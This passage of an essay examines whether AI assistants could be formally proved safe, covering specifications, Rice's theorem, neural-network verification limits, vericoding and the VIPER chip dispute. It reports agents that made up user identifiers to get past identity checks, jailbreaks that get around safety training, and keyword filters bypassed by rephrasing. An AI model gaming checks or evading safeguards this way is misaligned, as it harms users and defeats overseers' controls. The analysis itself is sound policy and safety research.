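Ammann wants the programme to succeed, so this concession is better evidence than the same claim from an opponent. But "seems intractable" is a judgement about present methods, and no theorem rules out a specification for chatbots. Ammann was also defending a research programme, whose researchers can choose their problems. One commenter, who had been offered co-authorship of the position paper, complained that advocates point to well-understood closed domains when they discuss feasibility, and to current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are needed. The commenter admitted that these are often different advocates. A proof mandate would combine the two positions, because it would demand guarantees from systems for which proponents of guarantees do not expect to have a specification.

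### Most software has no specification either

Mike Dodds plans verification projects for clients of the formal methods company Galois. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he argues that the problem goes well beyond AI. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity if it produces a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. That would be absurdly expensive but possible, because researchers have already verified a compiler and know what a correct one does. If the aliens wanted a verified web browser instead, humanity would fail, because nobody can state formally what a web browser is.

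Dodds writes that useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They also tend to describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it, to have the agreement of the people who build and use the system, and to change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system kernels, the famous successes of formal verification, have specifications like this, but Dodds thinks these systems are a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

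His main example is PDF, a document format that proved hard to specify even though an industry association maintains a standard for it and many programs read it. When a file won't open, people blame the program that reads it, so the makers of PDF readers have an incentive to accept faulty files. Each reader repairs them in its own way, so two readers may interpret the same file differently. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, but the result neither matched what real readers do nor settled what they should do. In a large collection of PDF files, most were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

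An assistant meets Dodds's criteria less well than PDF does. Its important effects are on its readers' minds and lives, so it has no clear boundary. Its users disagree about what it should do, and its developer replaces the model every few months.

Dodds is mostly talking about complete specifications, though, and safety may need much less. He mentions a tool for the programming language Rust that guarantees that a program has no memory errors without specifying anything else it does. A browser could have such a guarantee even if nobody can specify everything a browser should do. Advocates can fairly reply that a proof of safety needs to specify only the safety requirements, but for an assistant those requirements are vague. Engineers could specify, and perhaps prove, that the software running the model never writes outside its own memory, but that has little to do with whether the assistant's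 advice is harmful.

Making proofs easier to produce would not help much with writing the specification. Dodds suspects that once a good specification exists, verification is only a matter of effort and resources. If AI makes proofs easy, he expects people to verify every compiler and kernel quickly and then get stuck, because AI cannot determine what they want a system to do.

### Why a constitution is not a specification

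AI companies publish documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These can be long and discuss hard cases in detail, so a legislator might reasonably wonder why developers can't prove that a model complies with the document written for it.

A formal specification leaves nothing to interpretation, so a sentence such as "be honest, but be considerate" does not qualify as one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, raises this problem with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles. Two principles may conflict, and nobody can prove or disprove that the model complies with any one of them.

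The text needs an interpreter, which in this kind of training is often another language model. One could formalise this by requiring that the judging model always answer "compliant", but that would again be a rule about a classifier, with the weakness described above.

Training on a constitution can change how a model behaves, and a regulator could use the document to judge a developer's conduct. Ammann objects that it's unclear how its text translates into the model's behaviour. The constitution's content is not the obstacle, since even a poor rule can have a formal specification.

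### Rules stricter than necessary

The most practical reply to these objections is to write rules that ensure safety, even if they also forbid some safe things. Critics had doubted that DNA synthesis machines could be provably safe, because a proof seemed to require predicting how a new virus behaves in a human body. Ammann suggests a simpler test, which would model how every protein encoded by the virus interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells and allow the virus only if none of these interactions could let it into a cell. This would also block some helpful gene therapies. In his comment, Omohundro proposes an even simpler rule, under which the machine would make only sequences on a biosafety board's approved list.

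The same approach works for a chatbot. A company could have doctors approve 10,000 answers and use that list as the specification. It would then be easy to prove that the program never outputs anything else. But the program could only return approved answers, so it could not help with a question that the doctors did not foresee. The robot arm lost some speed when people came near, whereas the chatbot would lose its generality.

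Advocates can also apply the rule to the whole system around the model instead of the model itself. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, a powerful one that nobody fully trusts and a simple one that engineers trust. The proof needs to show only that the system stays in a region from which the simple controller can bring it back, not that the powerful controller always behaves safely, and it needs to look only about two steps ahead. If the next steps would take the system out of that region, the simple controller takes over.

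System-level rules suit machines that can return to a safe state. Conversation often has no such state, because stopping it does not undo what a user has already learned, such as how to make a poison. Such rules are more useful against other dangers. Engineers can specify that a model has no network connection, or that it stops when an operator presses a button, whatever its output. These rules help contain a model, but they do not make its advice safe.

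Ammann also points out that every approach to safety has to express what people want, and that most face a similar gap between what people intend and what they state. Outsiders can at least inspect an explicit specification and, as Ammann argued in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, debate it, instead of leaving one research team to decide that its system is safe enough.

This is a good argument for writing specifications wherever people can. It is a weaker argument for requiring proof, because other methods can work with a vague specification. Two people who disagree about borderline cases can still test an assistant and learn that it gives very bad advice about insulin. A prover cannot start until someone has resolved the disagreement or written a rule that avoids it.

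### Letting AI draft the specification

Like Omohundro, Ammann wants AI to help with the drafting. It could suggest parts of a model, propose edits and generate surprising counterexamples that show human experts the gaps in their rules. Ammann thinks full automation would be a mistake because the experts would inherit the drafting model's errors or bad intentions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour for machines such as drones. AI would propose candidate requirements, and software checks, experiments and human reviewers would gradually establish whether they are right. An instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" becomes precise only once someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment.

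So far AI has been much better at writing well-formed formulas than at writing formulas that match the intended rule. Suppose a bank requires an agent to check a customer's identity before showing account data. A model might write a formula that requires the agent to do both at some point. The formula is well formed, so a checker would accept it, but it permits the agent to show the data first.

Dantas and colleagues report how often this happens on Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate English descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote syntactically valid descriptions 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent had the correct meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. A verifier using a wrong description could report that a dangerous plan is safe.

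GPT-4o came out in 2024, and current models would probably do much better. The reviewers give seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty. Some newer tools split complicated requirements into simpler ones, or ask the user to clarify ambiguous ones. Dantas and colleagues found that these methods reduce errors of meaning but don't eliminate them, and none of the studies they reviewed reported an error rate below 10 per cent in open-ended domains.

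The main obstacle for assistants is that nobody has a correct formal version of "never give harmful advice" to compare a draft with, and better models will not necessarily remove it. Planetarium can score a translation because somebody already knows the correct one. Asking the user works only if the user knows the answer. When Dodds asks clients whether a specification should allow some unusual behaviour, they tend to reply that they have never thought about it. AI can make these conversations faster and find more of the awkward cases, which would help a great deal with a warehouse robot. With harmful advice, however, people may disagree about each awkward case.

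### Are agents easier to specify?

Agents act through tools, such as functions that refund a payment or delete a file. Dantas and colleagues treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of such actions, a₁ to aₙ, and a safety property as a statement in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. The bank's rule then has an exact form: whenever an action aᵢ shows the data of customer *c*, an earlier action aⱼ (*j* < *i*) has verified the identity of *c*. A program can check this from the log, without a definition of harm or a model of the customer's psychology.

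Rules like this are precise enough to enforce. Agent-C, one of the systems in the review, blocks a language model from producing any tool call that would break a rule about the order of actions. In its developers' tests, it raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5 and from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also completed more tasks, because the system steers the model to a permitted action instead of stopping it.

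These successes come from closed domains, where the developer knows every tool and what it does. Even there, a rule can fail to achieve its purpose. In another study covered by the review, agents made up user identifiers to get past identity checks, so a good specification would have to define what makes an identifier genuine as well as require a check. Rules can also fail because of ordinary exceptions. In the interview, Goldhaber gave the example of a rule that a self-driving car must not cross a double yellow line. The rule is almost always right, but it is wrong when a person is lying in the road.

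Safe tool use becomes harder to specify as the tools become more general. A function named "refund payment" has a few inputs and a known effect. A function that sends an email takes any text, so specifying which emails are harmful raises the same problem as specifying which advice is harmful. An agent that can type any command into a computer connected to the internet can affect other people's systems in ways that depend on faults in those systems, so a full specification would have to describe faults that nobody has found yet. The most popular general-purpose agents have tools of this kind because they let the agents do jobs that their makers did not list.

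Still, a rule about actions, such as "never transfer money without the account holder's confirmation," can apply to every job an agent does. Developers can therefore write specifications for agents that cover particular dangers, though not harm in general. A law could require that a person approve every email before an agent sends it, and a program could check that the agent complied. The person would still have to judge whether the email is cruel, fraudulent or bad advice.

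## Can an AI model be proved to meet a specification once one exists?

Some rules for an assistant are easy to state formally because they don't require a definition of harm or a model of the reader. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) mentions the rule that a language model should start every new sentence with a capital letter. Under a proof mandate, the developer would also have to prove that the model obeys the rule for every possible input. Some critics think theorems about the limits of computation make such a proof impossible, and others think the models are too big for one.

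### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on the program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "never stops". The decider would be wrong about that program.

Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code contains the word "delete", which any text editor can check.

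The proof shows that such a procedure would solve Turing's problem. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether a program ever deletes the user's files. To find out whether some program P stops, one could write a new program Q that simulates P in isolation and then deletes the files. Q deletes the files if and only if P stops, so the checker's result for Q would show whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for another property if the last step of Q is changed.

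Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs. It doesn't rule out proofs of safety for particular programs, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. For example, a two-line proof can show that a program that prints the time and then stops deletes no files, and the developers of the seL4 kernel proved it correct. The theorem is therefore consistent with Omohundro's claim that engineers can design a system from the outset so that a proof is possible.

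The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the model reads a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, and stops at a limit. But it does apply to the programs that AI agents write, which can loop for as long as the computer stays on. Writing and running such programs is a large part of what agents do.

### What a sound checker gives up

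*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies an assistant that writes programs and a checker that must decide from the code alone whether each may run. The checker works from a finite rulebook, and every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time, in effect a proof certificate. The three rules for programs are that they must never perform a forbidden action, their published output must not depend on a secret, and they must eventually answer every request.

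A rulebook can identify every program that breaks the first rule, because a forbidden action shows up in a finite record of the run. But no sound rulebook can approve every program that obeys the rule. A record of a thousand steps without a forbidden action doesn't show what happens at the next step. For secrecy and for answering requests, no rulebook can identify every program that breaks the rule either.

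One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. A certificate for the program would therefore prove the conjecture, and nobody had a proof when the paper came out in November 2026.

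A second example shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify this program, because the certificate would trigger the action and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe because it never performs the action. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. Adding a special case to certify this program doesn't help, because the same construction then produces another safe program that the revised rulebook can't certify.

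A sound but incomplete checker therefore fails to certify infinitely many safe programs, but we can infer little from this about how many useful ones it misses. Pérez-Acle tried all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a toy language. Sound methods certified 98.2 per cent of them for the first rule and were never wrong. For secrecy they certified 42.6 per cent of the programs whose status was known. Cruder checks miss more. The check "contains no forbidden action" admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe toy machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. These machines are tiny, and the share fell as they grew.

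I don't think this loss is a serious objection to a proof mandate for code that agents write, because an agent whose program fails the check can write a simpler one that does the same job. Linux already has such a verifier for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the operating system's kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe, and programmers have learned to write programs that pass. Pérez-Acle points out that a checker can misclassify some programs, as long as it has a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none it must reject. Similarly, a proof mandate is tolerable provided that the list of provable systems includes those people need. No theorem settles whether that list includes general-purpose assistants.

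Limiting how long programs can run doesn't give the regulator a check that is both quick and always right. If every program must stop within an hour, a checker can get the right answer by running the program for an hour in isolation. But someone can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take about an hour. Any faster checker must refuse some safe programs or approve some unsafe ones.

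Legislators can avoid part of the difficulty by wording a rule so that a finite record can prove compliance. For example, every program that complies with the rule "publish a signed statement before acting" can be shown to do so. No finite record can prove that a program will never do something, and most of what people want from a safety law is a guarantee of that kind.

### Finite, but far too large

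Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, take Gödel's completeness theorem to mean that a safety property without a proof can be violated. This doesn't follow for programs with unlimited memory. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, whatever consistent axioms a prover uses, some programs are safe but can't be proved safe from those axioms. Their argument depends on real computers being finite, and a language model is finite in the same way if it has a fixed context, which is the amount of text it can read at once.

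If a model always writes its most probable next token, the capital-letter rule can in principle be proved or disproved for it, and showing this doesn't require Gödel's theorem. A model that reads 1,000 tokens, each one of 100,000 possible tokens, has 10 to the power 5,000 possible inputs. Either some input makes the model start a sentence with a small letter, or the complete list of calculations, one for each input, proves that none does. Chat models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities instead. Every token then has some chance above zero, so it is false that the model will "never" start a sentence with a small letter.

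The list is far too long for anyone to produce. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had checked a trillion trillion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 10^122 inputs by now. Most current assistants can read far more than 1,000 tokens.

A usable proof has to cover a great many inputs at once, as the robot arm's proof covered every path a person might take. This is possible only if the system has some regularity that the proof can use. Stanovsky and colleagues compare AI with car safety. By Newton's second law, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres per hour will also protect them at lower speeds, so a single test covers a whole range. Nobody knows a comparable law for the billions of learned numbers inside a language model, which may have picked up any pattern that worked during training. In Stanovsky and colleagues'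 invented example, a toy's chatbot passes a safety test because every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help".

They also report that checking the capital-letter rule for all inputs is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that hard cases exist for simpler networks. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks anybody could construct, and a particular network may be easy to check. A developer could also add a few lines of ordinary code that capitalise the first letter of each sentence, then prove that those lines follow the rule. This would verify the system around the model but not the model itself.

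Even for a finite model, a violation of the specification can be proved simply by giving the input that causes it, but the shortest proof that no violation exists may be too long for anyone to write down. A model without a proof could therefore be unsafe, or it could be safe with a proof too long to write.

### How large a network has anyone verified?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, made the practical objection in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but called model weights completely intractable to reason about. Even a very small model has a few billion parameters, which is "wildly larger than formal verification tools can usefully verify". The tools also tend to treat the numbers in a network as exact, but real chips round them, so a proof may not hold for the network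 when it runs.

The tools pass whole ranges of inputs through the network at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose the specification requires that z never exceed 3. It never does, because z equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. But interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, finds that y₁ and y₂ can each reach 2 and doesn't account for the fact that they can't both do so at once. It concludes that z might reach 4, so this sound but incomplete method reports "unknown".

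A more precise method keeps track of how y₁ and y₂ depend on the inputs and proves the property immediately. Another way is to cut each input's range in half, which makes four smaller squares, and apply the simpler method to each. The upper limit for z is then 3 in two squares and 1 in the other two, so the property holds everywhere. With enough well-chosen splits this becomes a complete method, but the number of pieces can double with every split. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, so halving each range would give 2 to the power 3,072 pieces.

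Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving that the specification held in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. These problems require much less than a safety law would.

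| Network | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two safety conditions hold at every state in a bounded space |
| Adviser that helps aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Its advice obeys stated rules over ranges of flight conditions |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Its label stays the same throughout a box around one sentence and its paraphrases |
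| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label of one picture survives colour changes of up to 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label of one picture survives small changes to some or all of its pixels |

In the table, the properties that cover a whole space of situations were proved only for networks with a few thousand parameters and a handful of inputs. The property proved for the largest network covers only inputs close to a single picture. An assistant needs a guarantee that covers the whole space of situations, on a network much larger than any in the table.

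The sentence classifier comes closest to a chatbot. Its benchmark uses two collections of sentences, one about whether users are talking to a robot and the other about medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the 4,000-parameter classifier then labels. The tools prove properties of the classifier only. Nobody verified the language model, which determines whether every harmful phrasing of a question falls inside the box.

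Rounding causes trouble even in the competition. Ladner and colleagues fixed one version of one program as the reference for checking counterexamples, and they say borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere. The tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one. The organisers don't yet require a proof that an independent program can check, but they name this as a long-term goal. A proof mandate would require such a proof, so a regulator could not accept a tool's verdict alone.

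Developers could instead train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition included image classifiers trained for provable robustness with the best current methods. One classifier correctly labelled 83.5 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and provably kept the correct label for 66 per cent under colour changes of up to 2/255. At 8/255, the figures for a similar network were about 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 95 per cent of the pictures correctly.

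Researchers have begun to apply this work to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computed guaranteed bounds on the outputs of small models with up to 265,000 parameters, taking about 54 seconds per sample for the largest, and extended its method to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined classifiers that flag harmful requests, built on three language models. Without using written attacks, it found regions of harmful requests that the classifiers provably miss. At the classifiers' best threshold, the share of modelled harmful requests they were certified to catch was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, and 55 per cent for the older BERT. A more cautious threshold raised GPT-2 to 98 per cent and BERT to 100 per cent, but a threshold that catches more harmful requests usually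 blocks more harmless ones too.

How fast this will improve is uncertain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify graphics memory as the practical limit, since one wide layer can need 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They cut peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39 per cent, with no change in the results, by spreading the work over two processors. A second method halved the memory, but on deeper networks its bounds became so loose that they would prove little. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that the main exact methods still work only on small networks, but expects that checking individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible for properties that concern only inputs close to a given one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that work on certifying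 transformers, the type of network behind today's assistants, has concentrated on robustness to small changes in the input, not on rare harmful outputs.

### Replacing the network with verified code

Because large networks are hard to verify, Tegmark and Omohundro would deploy verified code in their place. They argue that neural networks are good at learning because training can improve their parameters in many tiny steps, while a search through all possible Python programs can't improve gradually in this way. Once training is over, they argue, the network is only one way of performing a calculation, and other software could perform it as efficiently.

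They describe two ways to get the code. The AI could write down what it has learned, as a physicist might express an intuition about falling objects in a formula. Or a second AI could read the network's internals and translate them. They admit that the first method may need an AI as intelligent as a person, which some researchers think would be too late. In the 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code, so the most capable systems might be the easiest to replace.

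So far researchers have extracted small pieces of models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) took a model of GPT-2's size, replaced some of its components with short programs, and verified, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, the mechanism that closes quotation marks. It does not aim to verify whole language models.

Tegmark's stronger evidence comes from "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. For sorting a list, the specification would require the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Tegmark reported success rates of 82 per cent in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny finds much of the proof automatically, with hints from the programmer, which probably explains part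 of the difference.

Tegmark also reported that success on an easier task, proving that existing code meets its specification, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. However, according to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), 96 per cent is the share that at least one of the tested models solved, and the best single model solved about 89 per cent. The task was to restore missing hints in Dafny programs, so it doesn't test work on a large code base. The improvement is still large, and the models tested are now old. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the leading systems prove over 90 per cent of miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

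A verifier can certify only what the specification mentions, so a vericoding success rate can include programs that behave differently from a reference version. Newer work also measures this difference. *SkillForge* (2026), which generates Dafny programs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, counts separately how often a program passes the verifier and how often it also does the same thing as the reference version.

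### Proof is getting cheap

Two results from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the benchmark figures are out of date. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

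If AI can do that, the cost of proofs will soon stop being a good reason to leave important software unverified. The tools are also becoming easier to build. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, which came second in the neural-network competition, in two months. Specifications will then be scarcer than proofs, as Galois's Mike Dodds expected. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) lists the shortage of engineers who can write formal specifications as a barrier to adoption.

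I think this is right for code, but it leaves out two things about the weights of a neural network. Both mathematical projects started from proofs that people had already written, and the agents made every step explicit. For software, Tegmark and Omohundro similarly rely on good programmers always having an argument for why their code works, which an AI can formalise. Nobody has such an argument for a trained language model. Its developers know how they trained it and that it usually refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but neither fact is a sketch of a proof that it will always refuse.

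The other difficulty is that the model may not meet the specification, in which case making proof easier would not help. Users have repeatedly found ways around the safety training of released models. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite a result showing that training leaves a model open to hostile prompts if it reduces bad behaviour without eliminating it. For many rules that a law might impose on today's assistants, a perfect verifier would return a counterexample. The developer could use it to retrain the model and try again, but would not have a proof that the model complied.

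### Would forced replacement ban today's assistants?

Today's assistants are neural networks, so a law that let companies deploy only proof-carrying code would force them to switch the assistants off until such code could replace them. Whether people would call the law a ban would depend on how soon the replacement came and how much it could do.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will beat machine learning at what machine learning does best, and so expects that people will always want a network for some tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree, writing that learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything humans know how to code. They hope AI can write what humans can't. Human programmers' failure to write such programs is weaker evidence against this than it was in 2023, because AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code. But a program for translation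 or conversation may need as many learned numbers as the network it replaces. Copying billions of weights into a Python file would make them no easier to verify, so replacement helps only where a much simpler program does the same job. Stanovsky and colleagues report that attempts to shrink large models consistently lose performance, though their finding concerns smaller networks rather than code.

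Even if AI manages to extract a program that can discuss anything, the developer will still need a specification for what it may say, and nobody has one for open-ended conversation. A program restricted to tasks with clear specifications could be certified, but it would not be general-purpose. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the restriction may not last once the program is good at giving advice. A user could turn it into an agent by writing a loop of a few lines that asks it which action to take next, has a robot carry out the answer, and repeats.

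The plan also needs an exception to its own rule. Tegmark and Omohundro want data-centre chips to refuse to run AI programs that lack a certificate, but the network that discovers the algorithms and writes the verified code would itself lack one. They could exempt research, but the law would then have to specify how a chip can tell a research run from a commercial service. Or they could require only a proof that the network stays isolated and that nothing except certified code leaves the building. The law would then be much easier to satisfy, because the proof would cover the building's defences instead of the network's behaviour.

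With either exception, companies could keep training large models and using them to write software. Tegmark's group is already helping to verify the messaging app Signal. Under such a law, a company could sell thousands of verified apps, controllers and spreadsheets, but it could not let the public talk to the model that wrote them.

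## Could a developer comply with a proof that shows little?

If the law requires a proof certificate but lets the company decide what counts as safe, a company whose assistant can't meet a demanding specification could prove some minor property instead and keep selling the assistant. A reader in the 2023 forum exchange predicted this. A proof checker can't prevent it, because it only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

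### Four ways to prove very little

Suppose a developer's software gives each request a risk score from 0 to 3, and the specification is "whenever the score is 3, the assistant refuses". If the scoring code never returns more than 2, no request can break the rule, so the developer can prove in one line that it always holds. The assistant could still explain to anyone who asked how to make a nerve agent. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. A developer could also prove any specification from assumptions that contradict each other, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

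A property can also be too narrow. A company might have ordinary code search each answer for 10,000 forbidden strings, such as "how to make sarin", and send a refusal instead if it finds one. The filter is easy to prove correct, since every answer that reaches a user has passed the search. It blocks some answers, but the assistant can still give the same instructions in French or with a hyphen in "sarin".

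Some narrow properties are worth proving. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists conditions that a certificate for an AI agent could cover: the agent doesn't leak data outside its permitted scope, stays within its budget, uses no forbidden tool or destination, acts consistently with its memory and task, and leaves a log that others can re-run. A program can check each condition. A bank would want its agents to meet all of them, but an agent that did could still use a permitted email tool to send a fraudulent letter. Such a proof would suit a law meant to prevent overspending, but it would be a poor way to comply with one meant to prevent catastrophes.

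Assumptions can also exclude the dangerous cases. Suppose the robot arm's engineers add a fence to their world model that keeps everyone at least 2 metres away. The speed limit applies only when somebody is within 1 metre, which now never happens in the model, so an arm that always moves at full speed gets a certificate. If a worker opens the gate to clear a jam, the certificate no longer applies. A checker can't tell whether the assumption is reasonable, because it can't inspect the fence. For an assistant, the equivalent assumption would be that users don't try to trick it, which excludes the people lawmakers are most worried about.

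Finally, a company can prove something about one component and advertise it as a proof about the whole product. Suppose the scoring code works properly this time, and a neural network chooses the score. The company proves that the software refuses every request that scores 3, and the proof isn't vacuous, because some requests do score 3. But the network might give a disguised request for a poison a score of 1, or the product might have a voice mode that bypasses the scoring software. The proof would still be valid, but it would be false to advertise the whole assistant as "formally verified".

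### A chip that its sellers called proved

Customers and officials have faced this problem before, with a much simpler product than an AI assistant. In the 1980s the British Ministry of Defence feared that computer errors would kill people, and a team led by John Cullyer at its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aviation and nuclear power. The team kept the design simple and made the chip stop if it met an illegal instruction or its memory failed to respond. In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that proof should eventually be mandatory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

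The team described VIPER at four levels, from a specification of what each instruction should do down to the logic gates. If each level provably implemented the one above, the gates would provably implement the specification. Promotional material went further and offered "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

Avra Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explains why that was misleading. Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had worked on the machine-checked proofs under contract to the Establishment. Her proof that the second level implements the top one took six months and more than a million inference steps, yet she wrote that it "does not actually ensure very much". Both levels used the same expression for the chip's arithmetic unit, so the proof worked whatever that unit did. She then tried to connect the top level to the third, which does describe the arithmetic.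 MacKenzie reports that she stopped in 1988 after more than seven million steps and left the proof unfinished. By then manufacturers had built chips and sellers were advertising them.

Even a finished proof would have left gaps. The top-level specification did not cover what happens when an operator resets the chip or when its memory fails to respond, so Cohn had to assume that neither event occurred. The reset function and the handling of memory failures were among the features meant to make VIPER safe.

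NASA commissioned an outside review from the company Computational Logic. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found that the link to the logic gates relied on simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns, and nobody had proved that these covered every case. The designers had simulated the arithmetic unit in eight slices of four bits, never as a 32-bit whole. The specification also didn't cover signed numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a program adds two of them correctly. Brock and Hunt called the claims of formal verification "unfounded".

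The dispute over VIPER led to legal action. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, forwarded a *Computer Weekly* report that Teknis, an Australian firm building railway-crossing controls around the chip, was threatening to sue. The ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation". In January 1991 Charter Technologies, the English company that had licensed the technology, sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

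The ministry had a reasonable defence of the chip itself. Nobody had found a fault in its design, and MacKenzie notes that it had received unprecedented checking. Others argued that most mathematical theorems don't have fully formal proofs either. Brock and Hunt credited the team with specifying the chip more thoroughly than ordinary engineering would have allowed. VIPER may well have been safer than its competitors, but buyers couldn't tell from the word "proof" which parts of it anyone had proved.

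A modern proof mandate would have caught VIPER's most obvious fault, because a proof checker rejects an unfinished proof. The mandate would still have accepted Cohn's first proof, which was complete and valid but did not show whether the chip could add. She warned that the word "verified" must not create "a false sense of security". Dantas and colleagues likewise warn that a certificate leads society to expect safety, which the specification behind it may not justify.

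### How good are the specifications that AI writes?

VIPER's specifications came from experts who wanted them to be right, and Cohn still found errors in them. Developers under a proof mandate would probably have AI write many of their specifications. If the same AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can make the proof easy by writing a specification that permits almost anything.

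AI does well at writing specifications for short, clearly stated programming problems. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) compared AI-written specifications with hand-curated reference versions. Of 188 cases, the AI's specification was logically equivalent to the reference in 150 and plainly inconsistent with the problem in only three. The researchers attributed the mismatch in 16 other cases to the benchmark itself, which shows that specifications curated by people need checking too.

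Results are worse when the program may be faulty, which is the case that matters to a regulator. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 human-written C programs, 903 of them wrong, for 500 contest problems. They gave models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a problem and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

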